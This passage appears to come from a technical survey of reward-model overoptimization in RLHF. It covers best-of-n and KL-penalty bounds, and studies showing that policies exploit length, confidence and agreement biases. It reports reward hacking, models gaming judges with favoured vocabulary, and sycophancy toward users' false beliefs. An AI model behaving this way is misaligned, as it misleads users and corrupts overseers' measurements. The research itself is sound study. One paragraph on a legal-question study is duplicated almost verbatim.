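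where TVₙ is the limit on total variation distance, 0.78 for best-of-16. This is a ceiling on how much true quality can improve, and doesn't promise that it will improve. But the same premise does limit the damage, since best-of-16 can then shift the average error by at most 1.56ε. If no answer is misrated by more than half a point, that is 0.78 points.

A uniform limit with a small ε covers the average error, the tails and the rare features, but it is very hard to justify. In the flaw example ε is 10, so the formula allows a shift of 15.6 points, more than the flaw could add. No sample of answers can show that ε is small, because the limit has to hold for answers nobody has seen. Laidlaw and colleagues reject premises of this kind for the same reason. They found that in many realistic cases a proxy can be off by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

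Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume much less about the proxy. They use its mean squared error under the reference policy, ε²_RM, together with *coverage*, which measures how readily the reference policy produces good answers. For a better policy π*, the coverage coefficient C is the average, over the answers of π*, of how many times likelier π* is to give that answer than the reference policy. If π* returns only the top 1% of the reference policy's answers, C is 100. When n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall of best-of-n compared with π* is, up to a constant factor, at most

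$$R\,\frac{C\log(R/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}})}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2}$$

where R is the largest possible reward. More candidates make it likelier that a good answer is among them, which shrinks the part containing C. They also give the proxy more chances to err, which increases the square root.

That square root grows with √n, faster than the KL bound, which grows with √(log n). The flaw example shows why the faster growth is realistic. If a flawed answer wins whenever one appears, best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time, and the average error is 6.3 points. The KL bound, calculated from the standard deviation, would suggest a rise of 1.1. With a mean squared error of 0.1, the square root is 10. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can grow this fast, using a constructed case in which the proxy's errors fall on answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

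Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can do well on every problem if coverage is poor. With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1 points, every method falls short of π* by at least 0.25 points on some problem, however many candidates it draws. Best-of-n can match this rate, up to logarithmic factors, only under a stricter condition called uniform coverage, which limits the probability ratio for every answer rather than just on average. Even then, the developer has to choose n well, and Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone can know the right n for each prompt.

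Aminian and colleagues connect the two kinds of premise with an adjustable measure of error,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{\beta(r-q)^2}\right]$$

This measure is the mean squared error when β is near zero, and it approaches the square of the largest error as β grows. For the flaw, it rises from 0.1 to 100 and is already 31 at β = 0.1. A developer can therefore call the same proxy accurate or dangerous, depending on how much weight the measure gives to rare mistakes.

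### Measured against what?

Every quantity so far, from the average error to the correlation, compares the proxy with true quality. Developers usually compare it with ratings held out of the reward model's training data. If the same kind of raters supplied both the held-out ratings and the training ratings, the comparison leaves out c and b.

Suppose a reward model reproduces the raters' average scores perfectly. As before, the raters add half a point per 100 words, the reference policy's answers average 250 words with a standard deviation of 100, and true quality has a standard deviation of one point and is unrelated to length.

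| Quantity | Against held-out ratings from the same raters | Against true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0 | 1.25 points |
| Standard deviation of error | 0 | 0.5 points |
| Correlation with the target | 1 | 0.89 |
| Largest rise in error with two bits | 0 | 0.83 points |

The left column assumes enough ratings per answer to average out their noise. A developer who had only that column would conclude that the first four assumptions hold perfectly. According to Afrin and Shihab's argument, nothing else in the ratings could correct that conclusion.

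Theoretical papers often don't distinguish true quality from what human raters prefer. Huang and colleagues remark that a developer can make the squared error small by fitting the reward model to human preference data, which they describe as standard practice. That is correct if true quality means whatever the raters prefer, as the paper's definition of true reward allows, but not if the chooser wants concise answers and the raters reward length.

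Experiments have the same difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their chi-squared penalty on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the "true" reward. With the best settings, the true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The two penalties scored close together, but results varied less between runs with chi-squared. If both reward models had learned to favor long answers, length would count as quality in all four scores. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on the larger model for comparison, because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

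Wahi describes a production system in which an independent measure did reveal the problem. An automatic prompt change raised the rate at which a judge model approved the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The change had made the system use vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. Fresh cases scored by the same judge would have shown the same improvement, because new inputs can expose memorized cases but not a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere. *Whether or Where?* likewise presents its diagnostic for the top end of a proxy's scores as an audit that requires independent ground truth.

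### Staying where the proxy is accurate

Developers who use KL penalties could fairly object that the penalties were never meant as a statistical guarantee. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and Kwa and colleagues say the penalties are usually meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, so that the reward stays accurate.

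A KL penalty also has a reasonable justification separate from the winner's curse. A reward model trained only on fluent text may give a high score to nonsense, and the penalty makes nonsense less likely. But this argument depends on the proxy being accurate near the reference policy, and accuracy in the sense that matters requires the same five assumptions.

The reward model favors length even on familiar text. When answers average 250 words with a standard deviation of 100, a 400-word answer is not unusual. The raters scored many like it, and the reward model correctly predicts that they will add points for length. Keeping the policy close to such text keeps the reward model's predictions of the raters' scores accurate, but those scores still favor long answers.

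*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows what the penalty does with an error of this kind. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce two outputs, the ratio of their probabilities under the best penalized policy is

$$\exp\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. The reference policy has dropped out, and the proxy alone decides. Take the earlier answers A, with a true quality of 7 and a score of 7.5, and B, with a true quality of 6 and a score of 8. If they start out equally likely and β is 0.25, the trained policy gives the worse answer 7.4 times as often as the better one. A larger β brings the ratio closer to one but never reverses it.

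Distance from the reference policy also doesn't reliably indicate where a proxy is accurate. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy overrates by one point, so the average error under the reference is 0.33. A policy that moves 0.28 nats from the reference, toward an output the proxy scores correctly, has an average error of 0.15. A policy that moves only 0.013 nats, toward the overrated output, has an average error of 0.40. A cap of 0.1 nats would allow the second policy and forbid the first, even though the first has less error.

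## When an exploited bias lowers true quality

Exploiting a bias can select answers that are longer or more flattering than an ordinary answer but no better, or answers that are worse, on average, than one drawn at random from the reference policy. Which happens depends on how the bias relates to true quality. If padding is harmless, raters' preference for length only weakens selection for good answers. But if padding makes the useful part of an answer harder to find, or if raters reward agreement with a user's mistake, the feature they reward also lowers quality.

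### The covariance condition

Suppose that quality and bias are jointly normal across the reference policy's answers to a prompt, and ignore rating noise for now. The average quality of answers with a given score then rises or falls in a straight line as the score increases, with slope Cov(q,r)/Var(r). Selection raises the average score by m standard deviations, where m measures the strength of selection. For best-of-n, m is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws, which is 1.77 when n is 16. For a policy that makes the best use of a KL budget, m is √(2KL). Multiplying the rise in score by the slope gives the change in true quality:

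$$\Delta q=m\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)}{\mathrm{SD}(r)},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(q,r)=\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(q,b)$$

Quality therefore falls only if Cov(q,b) is below −Var(q). The table shows best-of-16 results when quality has a standard deviation of one point and bias has a standard deviation of two points.

| Correlation of quality and bias | Change in true quality | Change in bias | Rise in proxy score |
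|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.33 | +3.34 | 4.67 |
| 0 | +0.79 | +3.16 | 3.95 |
| −0.25 | +0.44 | +3.09 | 3.53 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +3.06 | 3.06 |
| −0.8 | −0.79 | +3.16 | 2.37 |

With uncorrelated bias, most of the selection is wasted, but quality still improves by 0.79 points. With a correlation of −0.8, quality falls by 0.79 points while the proxy score rises by 2.37 points. A developer who saw only the proxy scores would record an improvement in both cases.

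Selection lowers average quality when the correlation between quality and bias is below −SD(q)/SD(b). No correlation can be below −1, so in the normal case a bias that varies less than quality can't have this effect. The length bias in earlier examples has a standard deviation of half a point, which is too small when the standard deviation of quality is one point. But if the quality of a strong model's answers to an easy question has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, any correlation below −0.2 is enough. The harm is then small, because best-of-16 can't lower average quality by more than 1.77 times the standard deviation of quality, or 0.18 points.

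Independent noise adds to Var(r) and leaves the covariance unchanged, so it weakens selection without changing its direction. For the last row of the table, noise with a standard deviation of one point would reduce the loss from 0.79 to 0.63. Collecting more ratings to remove the noise would restore the full loss.

A proxy that lowers quality in this way must be negatively correlated with quality among answers to the same prompt, but a test that pools prompts can hide this. In the last row, the correlation within a prompt is −0.45. If some prompts are easier than others, so that average quality varies between prompts with a standard deviation of three points, and the proxy tracks these differences exactly, the correlation over all prompts and answers is +0.81.

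The strength m changes the size of the effect but never its sign. If the covariance is negative, every budget above zero lowers quality, and a smaller budget only lowers it less. In the normal case, quality also can't rise and then fall as the budget grows.

### The case for optimizing harder

If a proxy's error is independent of quality and has light tails, more selection is better. Kwa and colleagues prove this for two kinds of selection. In Theorem 6, a chooser accepts only answers that score above a threshold. If quality has a finite average but no upper limit, and the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, the average quality of accepted answers grows without limit as the threshold rises. By Theorem 4, the same is true of training with a KL penalty as the penalty shrinks to zero.

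High scores usually contain some quality and some error, because extreme errors are rarer than combinations of moderate error and moderate quality. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normal, each with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point. A score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from 3 points of each as from 6 points of error alone.

Gui and colleagues extend this to quality that has an upper limit. If the error is independent of quality and either normal or Laplace (a distribution whose tails fall exponentially), adding a candidate never lowers the average quality of best-of-n, whatever the distribution of quality. As n grows, quality approaches its maximum with normal error but levels off below it with Laplace error. For example, if half the answers are right and the Laplace scale equals the difference in value between a right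 and a wrong answer, accuracy levels off at 73%.

A developer with a proxy of this kind would have no reason to limit selection except the resources it takes. However, the argument requires quality and bias to be independent. The formal statement of Theorem 4 doesn't list that condition, but Kwa and colleagues include it when they discuss their assumptions. The normal case with a correlation of −0.8 shows why it is needed, since quality and bias both have light tails, yet quality falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

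### An error that averages zero everywhere

It is not enough for the proxy to be right on average at every level of quality, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, quality is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. For answers within one point of the mean, the proxy's error is also normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two points. The proxy scores all other answers, good and bad, without error.

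In this example the covariance between quality and error is zero, and the error is never larger on average than an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. But strong selection gives much worse results:

| Score required | Average quality, independent error | Average quality, error only on middling answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Above 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Above 6 | 1.34 | 0.41 |

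An answer that the proxy scores without error must be six standard deviations better than average to score 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. A middling answer can score 6 with an error of only about three standard deviations. Among answers that score above 6, middling ones outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one.

Average quality tends to one as the required score rises, rather than returning to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because among middling answers, the better ones need slightly less luck to reach a given score. Their conclusion still holds, since average quality would have grown without limit if the error had been independent.

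Quality can also end up below average. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normal with mean zero and its spread is largest at one particular level of quality, strong selection converges on answers of that quality. As in the earlier case of right and wrong answers, selection eventually picks the worst answers if the proxy is least reliable on them. In simulations where the error's spread grew with quality, quality was still improving at 512 candidates in all six settings. Where the spread shrank with quality, quality declined in four of six settings, and in one of them best-of-n became worse than a random draw. In one of the four declining settings, the proxy had a rank accuracy of 83%.

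Gui and colleagues also show what any decline requires. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at score percentile u, written as a fraction. The average quality of best-of-n is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

If Q rises all the way to the top score, true quality under best-of-n rises with n. If Q rises and then falls, true quality under best-of-n can also rise and then fall as n grows, but it can't have more turning points than Q. Best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of scores, so a defect in the top 1% has little effect at n = 4 and a large one at n = 100. Experiments that stop at a small n therefore can't rule out a decline at larger n.

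### Overoptimization curves

The best-known evidence that true quality can rise and then fall comes from 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, called the gold score, as true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates or reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

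As optimization continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β is not the strength of a KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the ratio is about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

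Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. A larger language model gained less from optimization, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The labels contained no rating noise, because they always favored the answer with the higher gold model score. The proxies' errors came from what they failed to learn. These errors act as a bias here, like the accidents of training discussed earlier.

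Gao and colleagues show that independent, normal noise would have made the gold score rise steadily with the proxy score, so something else must have caused the decline. They suggest that the proxies learned rules that hold only for ordinary answers. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length. That alone would make quality level off. Quality falls only if the extra length does harm or crowds out other features that selection had been improving. In related experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

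Kwa and colleagues also attribute the decline to dependence between error and quality. Their own tests found light-tailed rewards, and light-tailed error independent of quality would not have produced a decline. They suggest that answers with large errors may have features that are bad by the true standard, but they don't identify any. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, which could explain the decline without dependence.

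As in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's own mistakes count as quality. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Their experiments measure the gap between a proxy and its labeler, but not the gap between the labeler and what people want.

### Later experiments

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000, with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

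In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the achievable gain is limited by the smaller of the KL budget and roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so they advise increasing the budget as the data grow. This is sensible for errors that more data can correct, but it doesn't address a bias that the raters share, because the labels in their setup always come from the standard that defines quality, with or without noise. They also note that Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

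*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found the same pattern with judge models that score answers against a written list of criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with a weaker judge and had a stronger judge from another developer score answers to a separate test set every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 percentage points from its peak.

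Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve up or down and couldn't make the two curves diverge. This is true, but they acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could contribute to the divergence if those errors depended on features that changed during training. They therefore also examine which criteria the weaker judge wrongly marks as satisfied and how the answers change, and they find template-like shortcuts.

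Some studies can check true quality directly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions using a proxy reward. On 320 held-out examples, the model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 4, while answers grew by an average of 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon. The paper describes the behavior as strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may come from questions the model stopped answering.

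The model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 held-out examples. Training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 4. Answers also gained citations and legal jargon, and grew by an average of 86 words. The paper describes the behavior as strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may come from questions that the model stopped answering.

Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 answers per prompt, on tasks whose answers can be checked. In 6 of 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average, and all 6 were in code generation. With one reward model, correctness peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, selection lowered correctness from the start, and best-of-32 was between 7.6 and 17.1 points less accurate than a single draw. Harmful selection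 was therefore uncommon in these data, at least up to 32 candidates.

True quality can rise and then fall under an imperfect proxy, but Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which it can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover.

### Sycophancy as a worked case

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong, is a bias that directly opposes quality. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when optimization increases it. Let g be any bounded feature of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, Theorem 1 gives

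$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

The proof is short. As before, this policy reweights answers by e^(r/β), so the new average of g is 𝔼_ref[g·e^(r/β)] divided by 𝔼_ref[e^(r/β)]. Subtracting the old average leaves the covariance. For best-of-n, the multiplier is nUⁿ⁻¹, where U is the answer's score percentile as a fraction, and Theorem 3 gives

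$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]=n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(g,\,U^{n-1}\right)$$

Neither formula requires normal distributions. If g is true quality, they give the exact change in quality, provided quality is bounded.

Under weak optimization, the change is approximately Cov(g,r)/β. If an answer either has or lacks the feature, the sign of this covariance depends only on whether answers with the feature score higher or lower on average than answers without it. For example, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct the user.

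This matches the covariance condition from the normal case. Suppose a correction is worth one point more than agreement, raters give agreement a bonus of B points, and a share p of answers agree. Then Var(q) is p(1−p) and Cov(q,b) is −B·p(1−p), so quality falls when B is greater than 1.

With a bonus of two points, agreeing answers score one point higher. If half of the reference policy's answers agree and β is 1, the trained policy agrees 73% of the time. If only 5% of the reference policy's answers agree, the trained policy agrees 12.5% of the time. As Shapira and colleagues point out, optimization has little to amplify when the model almost never endorses the false belief.

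Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can matter more than the averages. This can mislead a developer, as one of the paper's examples shows if we reverse its roles. Suppose half of the answers correct the user, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user, and nine-tenths of these score 0 while one-tenth score 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.5, so mild selection favors corrections.

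| Candidates (n) | Winners that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

A developer who tested only best-of-2 and best-of-4 would conclude that the proxy reduces sycophancy.

### From raters to rewards

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward back to the raters. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one. The proof of Theorem 4 shows that if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the average of these log-odds equals the average learned reward for agreeing answers minus the average for correcting ones. The learned reward is therefore higher on average for agreement exactly when the average log-odds is positive. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.41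 points higher on average.

The average log-odds can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 5% are so bad that they win only one in 10,000. Agreement then wins 57% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is 0.08 points lower. We therefore can't tell from how often raters prefer agreement whether the reward model gives it a higher average reward.

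Theorem 5 covers raters whose preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If all the relevant actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are off by ε on average, the difference in reward is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1−δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the correction is 0.22, so an average log-odds of 0.41 guarantees a reward difference of at least 0.18 points. Both theorems assume unlimited comparison data, so they describe the bias that remains without sampling noise.

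Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. In some prompts, a user asked a factual question and added a tentative suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model was told to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were accurate and corrected mistakes. Three public reward models trained on human preferences, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

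The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the kind of answer the reward model favored, and applied best-of-n to ordinary answers from a different language model. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

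Selection by a reward model should favor the kind of answer that the model scores higher. The more informative result is that scores for one model's instructed answers predicted how selection affected another model's ordinary answers. The 30–40% figure is a less certain measure of a preference for agreement itself. The two sets of instructions may have produced answers that differed in tone as well as content, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the difference could have come from the reward model scoring an encouraging tone higher.

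## Evidence that labelers and reward models share their errors

How much systematic bias matters in practice depends on how much of a real proxy's error is systematic. If reward models mostly made independent, random mistakes, more ratings and a modest information budget would help a lot. Some researchers test this by changing one feature of an answer, such as its length or tone, and checking whether scores move in a consistent direction. Others give the same answers to several evaluators and measure how often they err on the same ones.

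### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that longer answers accounted for much of the apparent improvement from RLHF. Researchers had noticed early on that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-7B on three tasks with different sources of ratings, sorted the answers into groups of similar length, and compared reward scores before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group came from something other than length, and the rest came from longer answers.

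| Task | Source of ratings | Average length before and after, in tokens | Reward gain not due to length | Same, with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | People's comparisons | 100 and 230 | 2% | 15% |
| Technical questions | Upvotes | 203 and 257 | 53% | 57% |
| Assistant dialogue | Generated by a language model | 59 and 94 | 27% | 19% |

The 2% for WebGPT is rough because few of the answers written before training were as long as those written after it. This is one reason Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which held the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens (words or parts of words). Length still produced more than 80% of the gain on two of the three tasks. That roughly fits the earlier calculation for a proxy that mixes quality and bias, in which a smaller budget shrinks both gains by the same proportion. Length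 may have mattered less on the third task, which involved technical answers, because those answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on length, with the highest score at a set length somewhat above the starting model's average. Answers from the models trained this way beat the starting model's answers in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT questions, 59% on technical questions and 64% on dialogue. Models trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of comparisons.

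The judges in these comparisons were language models imitating human annotators, so they may have favored longer answers too. But length alone doesn't explain the wins. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the WebGPT and dialogue answers were longer than those from length-only training, yet they won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on dialogue. Training on length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to write more descriptively instead. If so, some of what the judges rewarded was real quality. The learned reward models still added almost nothing to what a word count could do.

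The reward models' scores correlated with answer length at 0.55 to 0.72. On WebGPT, balancing the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones reduced a reward model's accuracy on comparisons from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

Developers have since tried to train this preference away. Fein and colleagues tested a 2023 reward model built on the small language model DeBERTa and four newer ones at or near the top of a public leaderboard. For each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they had a language model write a wrong answer, a right answer of about the same length, and a long version of the right answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the short right ones 171, and the long right ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right answer above the wrong one.

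| Reward model | Short right answer | Long right answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

When answers were similar in length, the DeBERTa model did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It looked accurate in the second column only because the right answers were longer. All four newer models had the opposite bias and favored shorter answers. The AllenAI model scored the wrong answer above the right one 19% of the time when both were short, and 44% of the time when the right one was long.

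So the error changed direction but remained systematic. Selection with the older model would favor padding, while selection with the newer ones would favor brevity even at the expense of a correct answer. A KL budget limits selection the same way in both cases.

The four negative numbers are limited evidence. The three Skywork models came out of the same training process, so they are closer to one observation than to three. The long answers were also artificial, because a language model had been told to rewrite each solution to at least two or three times its length. Many readers would also mark down such a rewrite, though presumably not below a wrong answer.

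Ordinary candidates also differ in length by much less than the gap between 171 and 477 words. When Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of several hundred general prompts, the absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt averaged only 0.10 across the five reward models. If lengths and scores are normally distributed, best-of-64 with such a reward model would shift length by about 0.23 standard deviations. This small effect is a good reason to doubt that length is still the main error in current reward models.

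### Confidence

People who check answers miss more mistakes when the writing is assertive. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some answers sound authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors they noticed, and the researchers themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

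The crowdworkers undercounted factual errors overall, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers found more errors in the cautious answers. This comparison excludes refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't a neutral standard either.

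The crowdworkers do not seem to have been careless. In a companion experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong prompt, and the crowdworkers rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression of these answers seems to have affected their judgment of factual accuracy. New raters would make the same kind of mistake, even if they were attentive.

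Assertiveness also correlated (0.68) with the overall quality scores that a separate group of crowdworkers gave. That figure is harder to interpret because good answers may sound more assertive.

Reward models show a similar preference for confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from a standard test set and added a line to each answer stating a confidence level out of 10, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. This preference is defensible for a good answer, but a bad answer is more misleading when it states high confidence. When the worse answer stated high confidence and the better one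 stated low confidence, the reward models picked the worse answer far more often than they did without the added lines.

Leng and colleagues also compared two language models before and after preference training, using multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models' stated confidence varied widely before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterward. One of the two was trained directly on comparisons, without a reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

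To test verbal hedging, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right answers to questions from four test sets and checked whether the reward models still scored them above plainly stated wrong answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, since a reader who gets the right answer would rather get it plainly. Fein and colleagues therefore set out what the order should be: a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. Measured this way, the reward models did badly:

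- In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and test set, a plain wrong answer beat a hedged right answer more than half the time.
- In 19 of the 20, a plain wrong answer beat a hedged wrong answer more than half the time.

Skywork-Llama-8B topped the leaderboard, with 89.4% accuracy on the leaderboard's own test. On the math questions, it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one 73.5% of the time.

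The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On the same math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version in essentially every case, including questions it got wrong. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues had each of the five reward models select "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to go with an answer. The correlation between the selected confidence and whether the model got the question right ranged from zero for the DeBERTa model to 0.35 for the best model.

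All five reward models were biased against hedging, so no average of them would cancel that bias. The length bias differed in sign between models, so averaging the DeBERTa model with a newer one would cancel some of it.

These experiments use a single stock phrase or an added number to express confidence, while real answers express doubt in more varied ways. They show how scores respond to a change in stated confidence, but not how often that response determines the choice between real candidates. The effect on those choices could be as modest as it turned out to be for length.

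### Agreement with the user

In an earlier analysis of existing preference data, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models more strictly than most earlier studies had. They kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and recorded how often the model scored the suggested answer highest. An ideal reward model would always do so when the suggestion was right and never when it was wrong.

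| Reward model | Agreed with a right suggestion | Agreed with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58% |

It is harder to argue here that the preference isn't an error, because the questions have right answers and the reward models had already found them. The DeBERTa model got all of these questions right without a hint, but only 60% right after a *correct* hint (first column). Evidently any change to the prompt threw it off, so some of its 63% in the second column is probably confusion and not deference. The AllenAI result is much clearer evidence of deference, because right suggestions almost never disturbed that model, but a wrong one changed its choice more than half the time.

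All of these rates are well above zero, but the highest is more than twice the lowest, so this bias also depends a lot on the reward model. Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing answers scored higher on 30–40% of prompts, so correcting answers still scored higher on most prompts.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one was given no special instructions. The researchers separately tested how well each version kept to the correct answer when a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong one.

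| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% |

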